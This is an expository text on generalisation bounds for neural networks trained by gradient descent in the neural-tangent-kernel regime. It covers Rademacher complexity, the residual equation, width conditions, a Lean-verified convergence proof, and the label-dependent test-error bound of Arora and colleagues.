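# Generalisation bounds for neural networks trained by gradient descent in the neural-tangent-kernel regime

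## What is being bounded: test error, uniform convergence and the tangent kernel

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a trained model's error on data outside its training set. Such limits are hard to obtain for neural networks, which are built from layers of simple units and often have millions of adjustable weights. One body of work obtains them for an extreme case, in which the layers are very wide and the weights start at random values. The network is trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Each weight then moves very little, and the network behaves almost like a linear model built on a fixed set of features. Those features define a function of two inputs called the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel and proved the first theorems about it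 in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In this setting, known as the kernel regime or lazy training, the errors on the training data follow a simple equation involving the kernel, which can also be used to bound the error on new data.

The setting is supervised learning. A sample consists of n examples, each an input x with a label y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, here between 0 and 1; for a classifier, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training loss is the average penalty over the n examples. The test loss is the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. We cannot compute the test loss exactly because the distribution is unknown, so theorists try to bound the gap instead.

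The classical worry about the gap is overfitting. Sutherland (2024), in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrates it by fitting polynomials to noisy points around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. At degree 14 the training error rounds to 0.00 and the test error is above 778,000. The traditional remedy is a penalty for the size of the model class. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, start from a version for classifiers with two labels. With high probability, the test error of every function in the class exceeds its training error by at most a constant times √(V/n), where V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks V grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, as Arora,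 Du and colleagues (2019) note in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Once a network has many more weights than examples, the penalty is so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning it is no lower than the largest value the error could take.

### The random-label experiment

Large networks still generalise well, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the conflict clear with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Without the usual measures against overfitting, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 85.75% accuracy on the test images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the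 same architecture, optimiser and settings. The network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes.

So the gap was about 14 percentage points in one run and about 90 in the other. Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of weights or the training procedure has the same value in both runs. To be valid for the random labels, it must be at least about 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels. Explicit regularisation does not avoid this problem. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, this network could still fit the random labels perfectly, though a different architecture, AlexNet, failed to converge on them. With true labels, removing all explicit regularisation lowered test accuracy by only a few points.

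Fitting arbitrary labels does not take a very large network, since Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights in a network with one hidden layer are enough for n inputs of dimension d. They project the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two coincide, and give each input a neuron that switches on just before that input's position and stays off for all earlier ones. The matrix of neuron outputs on the training inputs is then triangular with a positive diagonal, so it is invertible, and solving one linear system gives output weights that reproduce any labels. For the cropped CIFAR10 images, 2n + d is roughly 102,000, a sixteenth of the number of weights in the experiment's network.

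An architecture's nominal capacity is the set of functions it can express, and its effective capacity is the subset that training reaches. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out the idea that this subset is always small and simple: if it were, training on random labels should have failed, and it succeeded. The functions that training reaches may still be simple when the labels are orderly and complicated when they are not, so a useful bound has to take the labels into account. The kernel regime is attractive because it allows this.

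### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

The tool for turning "simple" into a number is a theorem about whole classes of functions. Consider first one function, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training loss is an average of n independent draws, so it lies close to the test loss, typically within a distance of order 1/√n. Training, however, picks its function after looking at the data, and may pick precisely the one for which this sample is misleading. The way out is uniform convergence: a guarantee that the gap is small for every function in a class at once, and hence for whichever one training picks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, state the standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every function in the class satisfies

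test loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

The number δ is the accepted probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and the last term grows as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.01, the term is about 0.02 for n = 50,000 and about 0.15 for n = 1,000. It arises because replacing one example changes the worst gap in the class by at most 1/n, and a quantity that depends this weakly on each of many independent examples is usually close to its mean. One third of the term accounts for the worst gap's deviation from its mean, and the rest accounts for using the complexity computed on the sample instead of its average over all samples.

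The remaining term contains R, the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class. Attach to each training example a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one with equal probability. Then

R = (1/n) · E[ sup Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ],

where zᵢ is the i-th example, the supremum runs over the functions g in the class (here, the losses of the candidate predictors), and the expectation E is over the signs. In words, R is how well the best-suited member of the class can match pure noise on these particular inputs. A class with a single function has complexity 0, since a fixed function agrees with random signs no better than chance. A class able to produce every pattern of plus and minus ones has complexity 1.

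Sutherland gives the usual argument for why a class's ability to match noise controls the gap. The test loss is the expected average loss on a second sample of n fresh examples, so the expected worst gap in the class is at most the expected worst difference between the average losses on the two samples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their i-th examples leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Each swap flips the sign of one term in the difference, so we can flip the signs at random, which introduces the σᵢ, without changing the expected worst difference. Splitting the difference into one part for each sample then gives the factor 2.

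The definition of R closely matches the random-label experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a class of networks that can fit random labels perfectly has a complexity of about 1, so the theorem places no limit on the error rate. A useful bound requires a smaller class that still contains the trained network. Even a valid uniform-convergence bound can be numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly, as Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*. From 2019 onwards, theorists disputed whether such bounds can explain generalisation in deep learning at all.

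If the loss changes by at most M times as much as the prediction, then by a standard result the complexity R of the losses is at most M times that of the predictors. For the absolute error capped at 1, M is 1. We therefore only need to bound the complexity of the predictors, which form a class of real-valued functions, and for one kind of class this takes a few lines.

### Kernels and the norm of a function

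A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, for some map Φ whose values may have infinitely many coordinates. The kernel matrix is the n by n table of the kernel's values on pairs of training inputs. It is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to chosen points xᵢ, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ). This equals the linear function ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ of the features, with w = Σᵢ aᵢ Φ(xᵢ).

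The length of that vector w is the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. It can be computed without writing down Φ, since ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). The difference |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′), so a function with a small norm varies slowly between similar inputs.

A function's norm also depends on the kernel. Sutherland's example is the kernel (xx′ + c)³ for numbers x and x′. Every positive c generates the same set of functions, namely all cubic polynomials, but a larger c makes the lower-order terms add less to the norm, so the norm depends more on the coefficient of x³. Norms under different kernels are therefore not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues found an example on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A kernel method that fitted the training labels exactly,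 with no regularisation, had a test error of 1.2%. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first reduced the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

Now take the class of all functions with RKHS norm at most B. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that its Rademacher complexity satisfies

R ≤ (B/n) · √( Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ) ),

where the sum under the root is the trace of the kernel matrix. (They print 2B/n, because their definition of complexity carries an extra factor of 2.) The proof is short:

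1. For f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, the sum Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) equals ⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢ Φ(xᵢ)⟩, which is at most B times the length of the vector Σᵢ σᵢ Φ(xᵢ).
2. The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length.
3. The squared length is Σᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Two different signs are independent and their product averages to zero, so on average only the diagonal terms K(xᵢ, xᵢ) remain.

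This bound depends on the size of the function rather than the number of features. If K(x, x) never exceeds some constant, the complexity is at most of order B/√n even when Φ has infinitely many coordinates. A theory of very large networks needs this property, and the bound provides it if a network can be treated as a kernel method.

### The tangent kernel

The link comes from linearising the network in its weights. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the random initial weights. For θ close to θ₀,

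f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is still a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, with the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) as its feature vector. The tangent kernel is the kernel of those features: K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩, a sum over all the weights of products of derivatives. It also has a direct meaning for training. When a small gradient step corrects the output on x′, the output on x changes in proportion to K(x, x′).

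In a finite network, this "empirical" kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes as the weights are trained. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, it converges to a non-random function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights. In the same limit it stays constant during training, and the convergence proofs of 2018 make the reasons precise for networks of finite width. The fixed features are a limitation because, as Zhao points out, theorems about lazy training may not explain how networks learn new features.

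The bound for kernel functions applies directly to the linearised network. The network's initial output f(x; θ₀) is a fixed function chosen before the data, and adding a fixed function to every member of a class does not change the class's Rademacher complexity. The remaining part is linear in the tangent features, with weight vector θ − θ₀. So if training moves the weights a distance of at most B, this part has RKHS norm at most B, and the bound depends on B instead of the number of weights.

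In the simplest case the infinite-width kernel has a closed formula. Arora and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0),

in which each aᵣ is a random sign that stays fixed, gradient descent trains only the vectors wᵣ, which start as Gaussian random vectors, and every input has length 1. The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The derivative with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the neuron is active, meaning that wᵣ·x is not negative, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing over neurons gives x·x′ times the fraction of neurons active on both. As m grows, that fraction tends to a probability, and plane geometry supplies it. Only the direction of wᵣ within the plane of x and x′ matters, and that direction is uniform around the circle. The neuron is active on x for half of the circle and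 on x′ for another half, and when the angle between the inputs is θ the two halves overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π. Since θ = arccos(x·x′), the kernel is

K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

The kernel K(x, x′) equals 1/2 when x = x′, 1/6 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart, and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training the output signs as well would add a second term, which Jacot and colleagues identify as the last layer's contribution.

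The complexity bound depends on the kernel only through its diagonal value. The n by n kernel matrix has trace n/2, so functions of norm at most B have complexity at most B/√(2n). For a loss with M = 1, the theorem's middle term, 2R, is then at most B√(2/n). With 10,000 examples, this limit is about 0.1 when B = 7, but it reaches 1 when B is about 71, which makes the theorem's bound vacuous.

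## 2018: how training errors shrink in a very wide network

The complexity bound for a linearised network depends on B, the distance the weights move during training. The training errors drive this movement, which stops once the errors reach zero. Bounding B therefore starts with finding how fast the errors shrink and in which directions.

### The residual equation

Let uᵢ be the output of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described above, with fixed output signs, on the training input xᵢ, and let yᵢ be the corresponding label. Training lowers the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − uᵢ)². This loss is neither convex nor smooth in the weights, so the usual tools of optimisation theory don't apply, but it is a convex quadratic in the n outputs. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, therefore tracked the outputs instead of the weights.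 They followed the training residual r(t) = y − u(t), the vector of labels minus outputs after training time t.

The derivation is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Example j adds a term ±rⱼxⱼ/√m to the velocity of every weight vector whose neuron is active on xⱼ. Summing the effect of all these movements on the output uᵢ gives a rate of change Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(t) rⱼ(t), where H(t) is the kernel matrix of the empirical tangent kernel, computed from the neurons active at time t. The labels do not change, so the residual satisfies

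dr/dt = −H(t) r(t).

This equation is exact at every width. Any model trained by gradient flow on the squared loss satisfies it with its own tangent kernel. In ordinary linear regression the matrix is constant, but in a neural network H(t) depends on the weights and can change during training, which makes the equation hard to analyse.

Suppose for now that H is constant. Then r(t) = e^(−Ht) r(0). Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the residual by the same matrix at every step, so after k steps

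r(k) = (I − ηH)^k r(0).

Let H have eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the component of the residual along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, independently of the other components. If η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, every factor lies between 0 and 1. The components with large eigenvalues then shrink quickly, and the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly.

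Suppose there are two training inputs, both unit vectors, 60 degrees apart. The infinite-width kernel formula gives a matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the network's outputs start at zero, the residual starts equal to the labels. Equal labels lie along the first eigenvector and opposite labels along the second, so the network learns equal labels twice as fast. At time 3, about 14% of the residual remains for equal labels and 37% for opposite ones. The speeds differ because correcting the output on one input moves the output on the other in the same direction, by a third as much, which helps when the labels agree and hurts when they differ. The gap in speed grows as the inputs get closer. At 10 degrees the eigenvalues are about 0.965 and 0.035, and opposite labels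 take about 28 times as long to learn as equal ones.

The same assumption of a constant kernel also fixes the prediction on inputs outside the training set. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, give the solution in the form

f(x; t) = f(x; 0) + k(x)·H⁻¹(I − e^(−Ht)) r(0),

where k(x) is the vector of kernel values K(x, xᵢ) between the new input and the n training inputs. As t grows the exponential vanishes, and the network's output becomes its initial output plus the function of smallest RKHS norm that makes up the initial residual. So if the kernel really is constant, its values and the initial residual determine everything the network will predict.

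### Why the kernel stays nearly constant

Du and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network the kernel matrix changes too little to spoil this picture. Their inputs have length 1, their labels are bounded, and the weight vectors start as standard Gaussian vectors. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, the infinite-width kernel matrix. If λ_min is positive and the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ_min⁴ δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights,

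‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ_min t) ‖r(0)‖² at all times t.

The condition on λ_min is mild, because it holds whenever no two training inputs are parallel. The tangent feature of an input x is a function of a neuron's weight vector w. It equals x where w·x ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere, so it jumps across the hyperplane w·x = 0. Inputs that are not parallel have different hyperplanes, so the i-th hyperplane contains points that lie on none of the others. Near such a point only the i-th feature jumps, and no linear combination of the other features can cancel the jump. The features are therefore linearly independent, which makes every eigenvalue of H∞ positive.

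At initialisation, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, so with probability at least 1 − δ every entry differs from the corresponding entry of H∞ by at most order √(log(n/δ)/m). When m is at least of order n² log(n/δ)/λ_min², the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ_min.

The rest of the argument looks circular. The residual decays if the kernel matrix keeps its eigenvalues away from zero, the matrix does so if the weights barely move, and the weights barely move if the residual decays. Each link has a short proof:

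1. *Decay.* Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ_min/2 up to some time. The squared length of the residual falls at the rate 2 r·Hr, which is at least λ_min‖r‖², and the exponential bound follows.
2. *Small movement.* A single weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖. With the residual decaying exponentially, the total distance is at most 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(√m λ_min), however long training lasts.
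3. *Few switches.* If no weight vector moves farther than R, a neuron can switch on or off for the input xᵢ only if w·xᵢ started within R of zero. That starting value is a standard Gaussian number, so the probability is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.
4. *A stable matrix.* The entries of H change only when neurons switch, each by at most 1.6R on average, and by 1.6n²R in total. By Markov's inequality, the total exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So if R is a small enough multiple of δλ_min/n², the matrix changes by less than λ_min/4, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_min/2.

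To avoid circularity, consider the first moment at which some weight vector has moved a distance R. Until then the matrix is stable, so the residual decays and the distance in step 2 applies. If the network is wide enough to make that distance smaller than R, no weight vector ever moves as far as R. A width of order n⁵‖r(0)‖²/(λ_min⁴ δ²) is enough. By Markov's inequality again, ‖r(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ, so the width needed for the argument is of order n⁶/(λ_min⁴ δ³).

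The proof depends on the factor 1/√m in step 2. The output adds up m neurons, each scaled by 1/√m, so it can change by a fixed amount when each neuron moves only a distance of order 1/√m. Wider networks can have more neurons that switch, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Chaudhari and Moura show this in a short version of the argument for networks that train only their biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. Over a fixed training time, at most order √m neurons switch for any one training input, so their share of all neurons, and with it the drift of the kernel, is at most of order 1/√m.

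Gradient descent takes finite steps, and a step can switch a neuron on or off. Du and colleagues therefore treated the few neurons that started close enough to the hyperplane to switch as a perturbation, and analysed the rest separately. The width condition is the same as for gradient flow, and with a step size η of order λ_min/n² the squared residual is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ_min/2 at every step. They also proved the gradient-flow result for training both layers together, with an extra logarithmic factor in the required width.

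The theorem of Du and colleagues improved on two results of the same year. The limit theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires infinite width, smooth activation functions and a finite training time, whereas the new theorem covers finite ReLU networks trained for unlimited time. Li and Liang had observed that most neurons never switch, but the width they needed grew as the target error shrank, so their result did not guarantee zero error for any finite network.

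### Lazy training as a matter of scale

Width is one way to obtain this behaviour, but the mechanism is more general. Zhao credits Lee and colleagues with the result that wide networks evolve as linear models under gradient descent, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach with the broader idea of lazy training. The idea is to multiply a model's output by a constant α. The kernel matrix then grows by a factor α², so the residual decays α² times as fast. If the output starts at zero, the weights travel a distance of at most

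√σ_max ‖y‖ / (α σ_min),

where σ_min and σ_max are lower and upper limits on the eigenvalues of the unscaled kernel matrix during training. Doubling α quadruples the speed of learning and halves this limit on the movement. For a large α, the model fits its labels before its features have had time to change. The condition on the initial output matters, because α would otherwise multiply the initial error as well.

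Increasing the width has a similar effect, and Zhao treats it as another way of raising the scale. Lazy training thus comes from a choice of scaling. Later evidence showed that practical networks often leave this regime.

### How wide is wide enough

Arora and colleagues extended the width condition to initial weights of standard deviation κ, between 0 and 1:

m of order n⁶ / (λ_min⁴ κ² δ³).

With a smaller κ, more neurons start close to their switching points, so smaller weight changes are enough to alter the kernel, and the network must be wider. For a small problem with n = 1,000, λ_min = 0.1 and κ = 1, the condition requires 10¹⁸ × 10⁴ = 10²² neurons, ignoring the constant and δ. Allowing a 10% failure probability (δ = 0.1) multiplies this by 1,000. The guaranteed training time is also long, with the number of steps of order n²/λ_min² = 10⁸ times the logarithm of the desired reduction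 in error. More data increases both the required width and the number of steps, because n grows and adding a training input can never raise λ_min.

Much of this width comes from crude steps in the proof. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of the argument but tightened its probability estimates. Du and colleagues had bounded the change in the matrix by the sum of the absolute changes in all n² entries, and had bounded that sum with Markov's inequality, which uses only the average. Song and Yang used the independence of the neurons to bound each entry much more tightly, then combined the entries by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This reduces the required width to order n⁴/λ_min⁴ times logarithms of n/δ, or about 10¹⁶ neurons in the example.

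Song and Yang obtained smaller powers of n for favourable data. Their bounds use a quantity α (unrelated to the output scale above), which limits how far a single neuron's contribution to the kernel matrix can be from its average. The required width is then of order n³α/λ_min⁴, up to logarithms. Since α can be as large as n, this can still grow as n⁴. If the inputs are also nearly perpendicular, the required width is n² times factors that depend on α and on the largest inner product, so it grows as n² only if those factors stay small. Song and Yang left open whether a width proportional to n is enough.

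Counting weights instead of neurons gives a milder condition. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved fast convergence to a nearby solution once the square root of the number of weights exceeds n. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, the condition requires more than 2.5 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as the convolutional network in the random-label experiment had.

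Convergence alone does not need such widths. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that 8 log(n/ε) neurons are enough to reach zero training loss with probability 1 − ε, which is about 92 neurons for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. But the input dimension must be of order n², here about a million, so that random inputs are almost perpendicular. Each neuron's output weight must also start at least as large as its input weights. The proof requires only that every training example keep at least one active neuron whose output weight has the right sign, not that the kernel stay constant. The result holds whether the initial weights are large or small. The kernel-regime theorems therefore need most of their width to keep the kernel constant, which makes the predictions computable.

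### A machine-checked proof

The convergence argument strings together results about random matrices, differential equations and eigenvalues, and an informal proof can hide an assumption at any join. In November 2026 Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, published a version in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if a computer can check every step. The network again has one hidden layer and an output scaled by 1/√m, and the loss is again the squared loss. There are three differences from Du and colleagues' setting:

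- The activation function is smooth and bounded, and Zhu verified the conditions for the function tanh. ReLU is excluded, because its derivative jumps.
- Training changes the weights of both layers but leaves the biases fixed.
- The neurons start in identical pairs with output weights +1 and −1. The outputs of each pair cancel, so the network starts at exactly zero and r(0) = y.

The theorem assumes that λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix, is positive and that the width meets explicit conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow then has exactly one solution, which satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ_min t/2). Informal proofs usually assume that a solution exists. The circular part of the argument took the most care. The version that Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, while the final version derives it from the first-exit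 argument.

Writing the proof in Lean also sharpened the informal analysis in two places. The first is the bound on how far H(0) is from its expected value. The standard estimate uses a worst-case limit in place of the variance of the random matrices, and writing out each step in Lean showed how loose this is. Using the actual variance, a known refinement, reduces the width needed for this step by a factor of 36 to 53 for 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, and 94 to 121 for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions. In the larger case, the width falls from 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000. These factors are numerical estimates for tanh, while Lean verifies the inequality behind them.

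The choice of distance also matters for the claim that a wide network differs from its linearisation by an error of order 1/√m. The usual proof multiplies the network's second derivative by the square of the distance the weights have moved, and both depend on how one measures distance. If distance means the largest movement of any single neuron, the second derivative can be as large as order √m, and the proof fails. With the ordinary Euclidean distance over all weights, the second derivative is at most of order 1/√m and the distance has an upper bound independent of m, which gives the 1/√m error. Zhu proved the Euclidean bound in Lean, assuming the residual decays, and derived the √m growth by hand.

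Neither improvement reduces the width needed to keep the kernel constant during training, which is the step that requires the most width. For tanh, the theorem still requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons with 16 inputs, and between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ with 32. The explicit conditions also show that a bound stated "up to constants" can omit a large factor. For inputs of length 1 and labels of ±1, the required width is about 450,000 × n⁴/λ_min⁴.

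### Why true labels are faster to learn than random ones

All these guarantees use only the smallest eigenvalue, so they promise the same speed for every set of labels of the same length. They cannot explain an observation from the random-label experiments, that networks fit true labels faster than random ones. Arora and colleagues replaced the upper bound with a near-exact formula in 2019. After k steps of gradient descent,

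‖r(k)‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢ·y)² ) ± ε,

where λᵢ and vᵢ are now the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞, and ε is an error that one may choose in advance. Half the square of this length is the training loss, so the loss is, up to that error, a sum over eigenvectors. Each term starts at the squared projection of the labels onto one eigenvector and shrinks at its own rate.

The proof compares the network with an imaginary one whose outputs start at zero and whose kernel matrix is always H∞. For that network the formula holds exactly, as in the constant-kernel calculation above. The real outputs differ because they do not start at zero, H(0) is not quite H∞, and some neurons switch. κ must be at most of order εδ/√n for the initial outputs to be negligible. The required width is of order n⁷/(λ_min⁴ κ² δ⁴ ε²), so it grows as κ shrinks. Substituting the largest allowed κ gives n⁸/(λ_min⁴ δ⁶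 ε⁴), so the more precise formula requires a wider network than convergence alone does. Song and Yang later reduced the n⁷ in the width condition to n⁶ and made the dependence on δ logarithmic.

Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are therefore quick to fit. If each label is instead set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the label vector's expected squared projection onto any unit eigenvector is 1, so on average the labels spread evenly over all n directions, including the slow ones. Whether real labels are quicker to fit than random ones has to be tested on data.

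Arora and colleagues tested this on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR, labelled +1 and −1, with 10,000 training images scaled to length 1. They trained a network of 10,000 hidden neurons by full-batch gradient descent, with step size 0.001 and κ = 0.01. On both data sets the eigenvalues of H∞ fell off quickly. The true labels had large projections onto the top eigenvectors, while random labels had nearly uniform projections across all the eigenvectors. The training loss fell faster with the true labels than with the random ones, as the formula predicts. They also used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, which should make training as slow as possible, and it was extremely slow.

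The agreement is qualitative, and the theorem does not cover the experiment. The network had 10⁴ neurons, but with n = 10,000 and κ = 0.01, even the weaker condition for convergence requires more than 10²⁹, ignoring constants, because λ_min is at most 1/2. The eigenvectors of H∞ nevertheless predicted which labels the network would learn quickly, and computing them requires only the training inputs. The same projections, each weighted by 1/λᵢ, make up the quantity Arora and colleagues used to bound the test error.

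## 2019: a test-error bound computed from the labels and the kernel matrix

That quantity is y·(H∞)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training labels and H∞ is the infinite-width kernel matrix. Written out in eigenvectors, it is

y·(H∞)⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ.

A label component of a given size adds more to this sum when its eigenvector has a smaller eigenvalue. Labels that gradient descent fits quickly therefore make the sum small, and Arora and colleagues proved that a small sum guarantees a low test loss. The theorem shows that a network generalises well if the target's components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are small. It doesn't show that this condition is necessary, as the review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents it, because the test error can be low even when the upper bound is high.

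### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns the same network as before, with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and fixed output signs. It assumes the following:

- *Data.* The n examples are independent draws from one distribution. Every input has length 1, and every label lies between −1 and 1.
- *Kernel matrix.* With probability at least 1 − δ/3 over the draw of the sample, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is at least some positive number λ_min.
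- *Initial weights and width.* The standard deviation κ of the initial weights is at most of order λ_min δ/n. The width m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ_min and 1/δ, whose degree the theorem leaves open.
- *Training.* Gradient descent on the squared loss runs with a step size η of at most order λ_min/n², for a number of steps of at least order log(n/δ)/(ηλ_min).
- *Test loss.* The loss takes values between 0 and 1, equals zero when the prediction equals the label, and never changes by more than the prediction does. The absolute error capped at 1 qualifies.

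With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the initial weights, the trained network then satisfies

test loss ≤ √( 2 y·(H∞)⁻¹y / n ) + C √( log(n/(λ_min δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant. The total failure probability δ covers three separate accidents, with a third for each: a kernel matrix with too small an eigenvalue, unlucky initial weights, and an unrepresentative sample.

The width does not appear on the right-hand side, so a wider network does not have a worse guarantee. According to Arora and colleagues, comparable theorems of the time required a sample size that grew slowly with the size of the network. Other bounds used properties of the trained weights, so they could be evaluated only after training. The main term here can be computed from the sample alone, by solving one linear system of n equations. The theorem doesn't assume that the labels come from a simple true function.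 It holds for random labels too, but the bound is then large.

For classification with labels of ±1, the same right-hand side bounds the error rate. The proof applies the theorem to the ramp loss, which is 1 when the output has the wrong sign, falls linearly to 0 as the output moves from 0 to the label, and stays 0 beyond it. The ramp loss satisfies the theorem's conditions and is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

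### How far the weights move

The proof starts from the distance the weights travel. Let Φᵢ be the tangent feature vector of the training input xᵢ at initialisation. One step of gradient descent adds η Σᵢ rᵢ Φᵢ to the weights, so each example pushes the weights along its own feature vector in proportion to its current residual. If the features stay fixed, the movement after k steps is

θ(k) − θ₀ = Σᵢ cᵢ Φᵢ, where cᵢ = η ( rᵢ(0) + rᵢ(1) + … + rᵢ(k − 1) ).

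The coefficient cᵢ is the residual on example i, accumulated over training. Write H for the kernel matrix, which stays close to H∞ in a very wide network. If the output starts at zero, the residual equation gives r(j) = (I − ηH)^j y. The geometric series then sums to c = H⁻¹y as k grows. The inner products of the feature vectors are the entries of H, so the squared length of the movement is

c·Hc = y·H⁻¹H H⁻¹y = y·H⁻¹y.

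The weights therefore end up at a distance √(y·H⁻¹y) from where they started. This is the shortest movement that fits the labels in the linearised network, because any other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every Φᵢ, which adds length. The distance is also the RKHS norm of the function the network has learned to add to its initial output.

When two training inputs are 60 degrees apart, H has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3. The equal labels (1, 1) have squared length 2 and lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3, so the weights move a distance of √(2/(2/3)) = √3, about 1.7. The opposite labels (1, −1) lie along the other eigenvector, and the distance is √6, about 2.4. When the inputs are 10 degrees apart, the distance is about 1.4 for equal labels and 7.6 for opposite labels. A function that has to change sign between two nearby inputs has a large norm, so the weights have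 to move far to produce it.

In a real network the features change slightly and the output does not start at zero. Arora and colleagues bounded both effects. The non-zero initial output adds at most order nκ/(λ_min δ) to the distance, which is at most a constant under the assumption on κ. Neurons switching on or off and the difference between H(0) and H∞ together add at most a polynomial in n, 1/λ_min and 1/δ, divided by m^(1/4) κ^(1/2). This term is negligible when the width m is large enough.

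### From distance to test loss

The trained network thus lies in a ball of known radius B around its initial weights, and the next step is to bound the Rademacher complexity of that ball. For a linearised network with this kernel, the complexity is at most B/√(2n). A ReLU network is not linear in its weights, so Arora and colleagues limited the movement of each neuron to R, in addition to limiting the total movement to B. The earlier convergence proof gives an R of order n/(λ_min √(mδ)).

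The network is exactly linear in its weights except where a neuron could switch. By the earlier estimate, that is a fraction of about 0.8R/κ of all neuron-example pairs, and each contributes an error of at most 2R/√m. Adding these up gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights,

complexity ≤ (B/√(2n)) (1 + (2 log(2/δ)/m)^(1/4)) + 2R²√m/κ + R√(2 log(2/δ)).

Since R shrinks like 1/√m, everything except B/√(2n) vanishes as the width grows, which is why the width drops out of the final bound.

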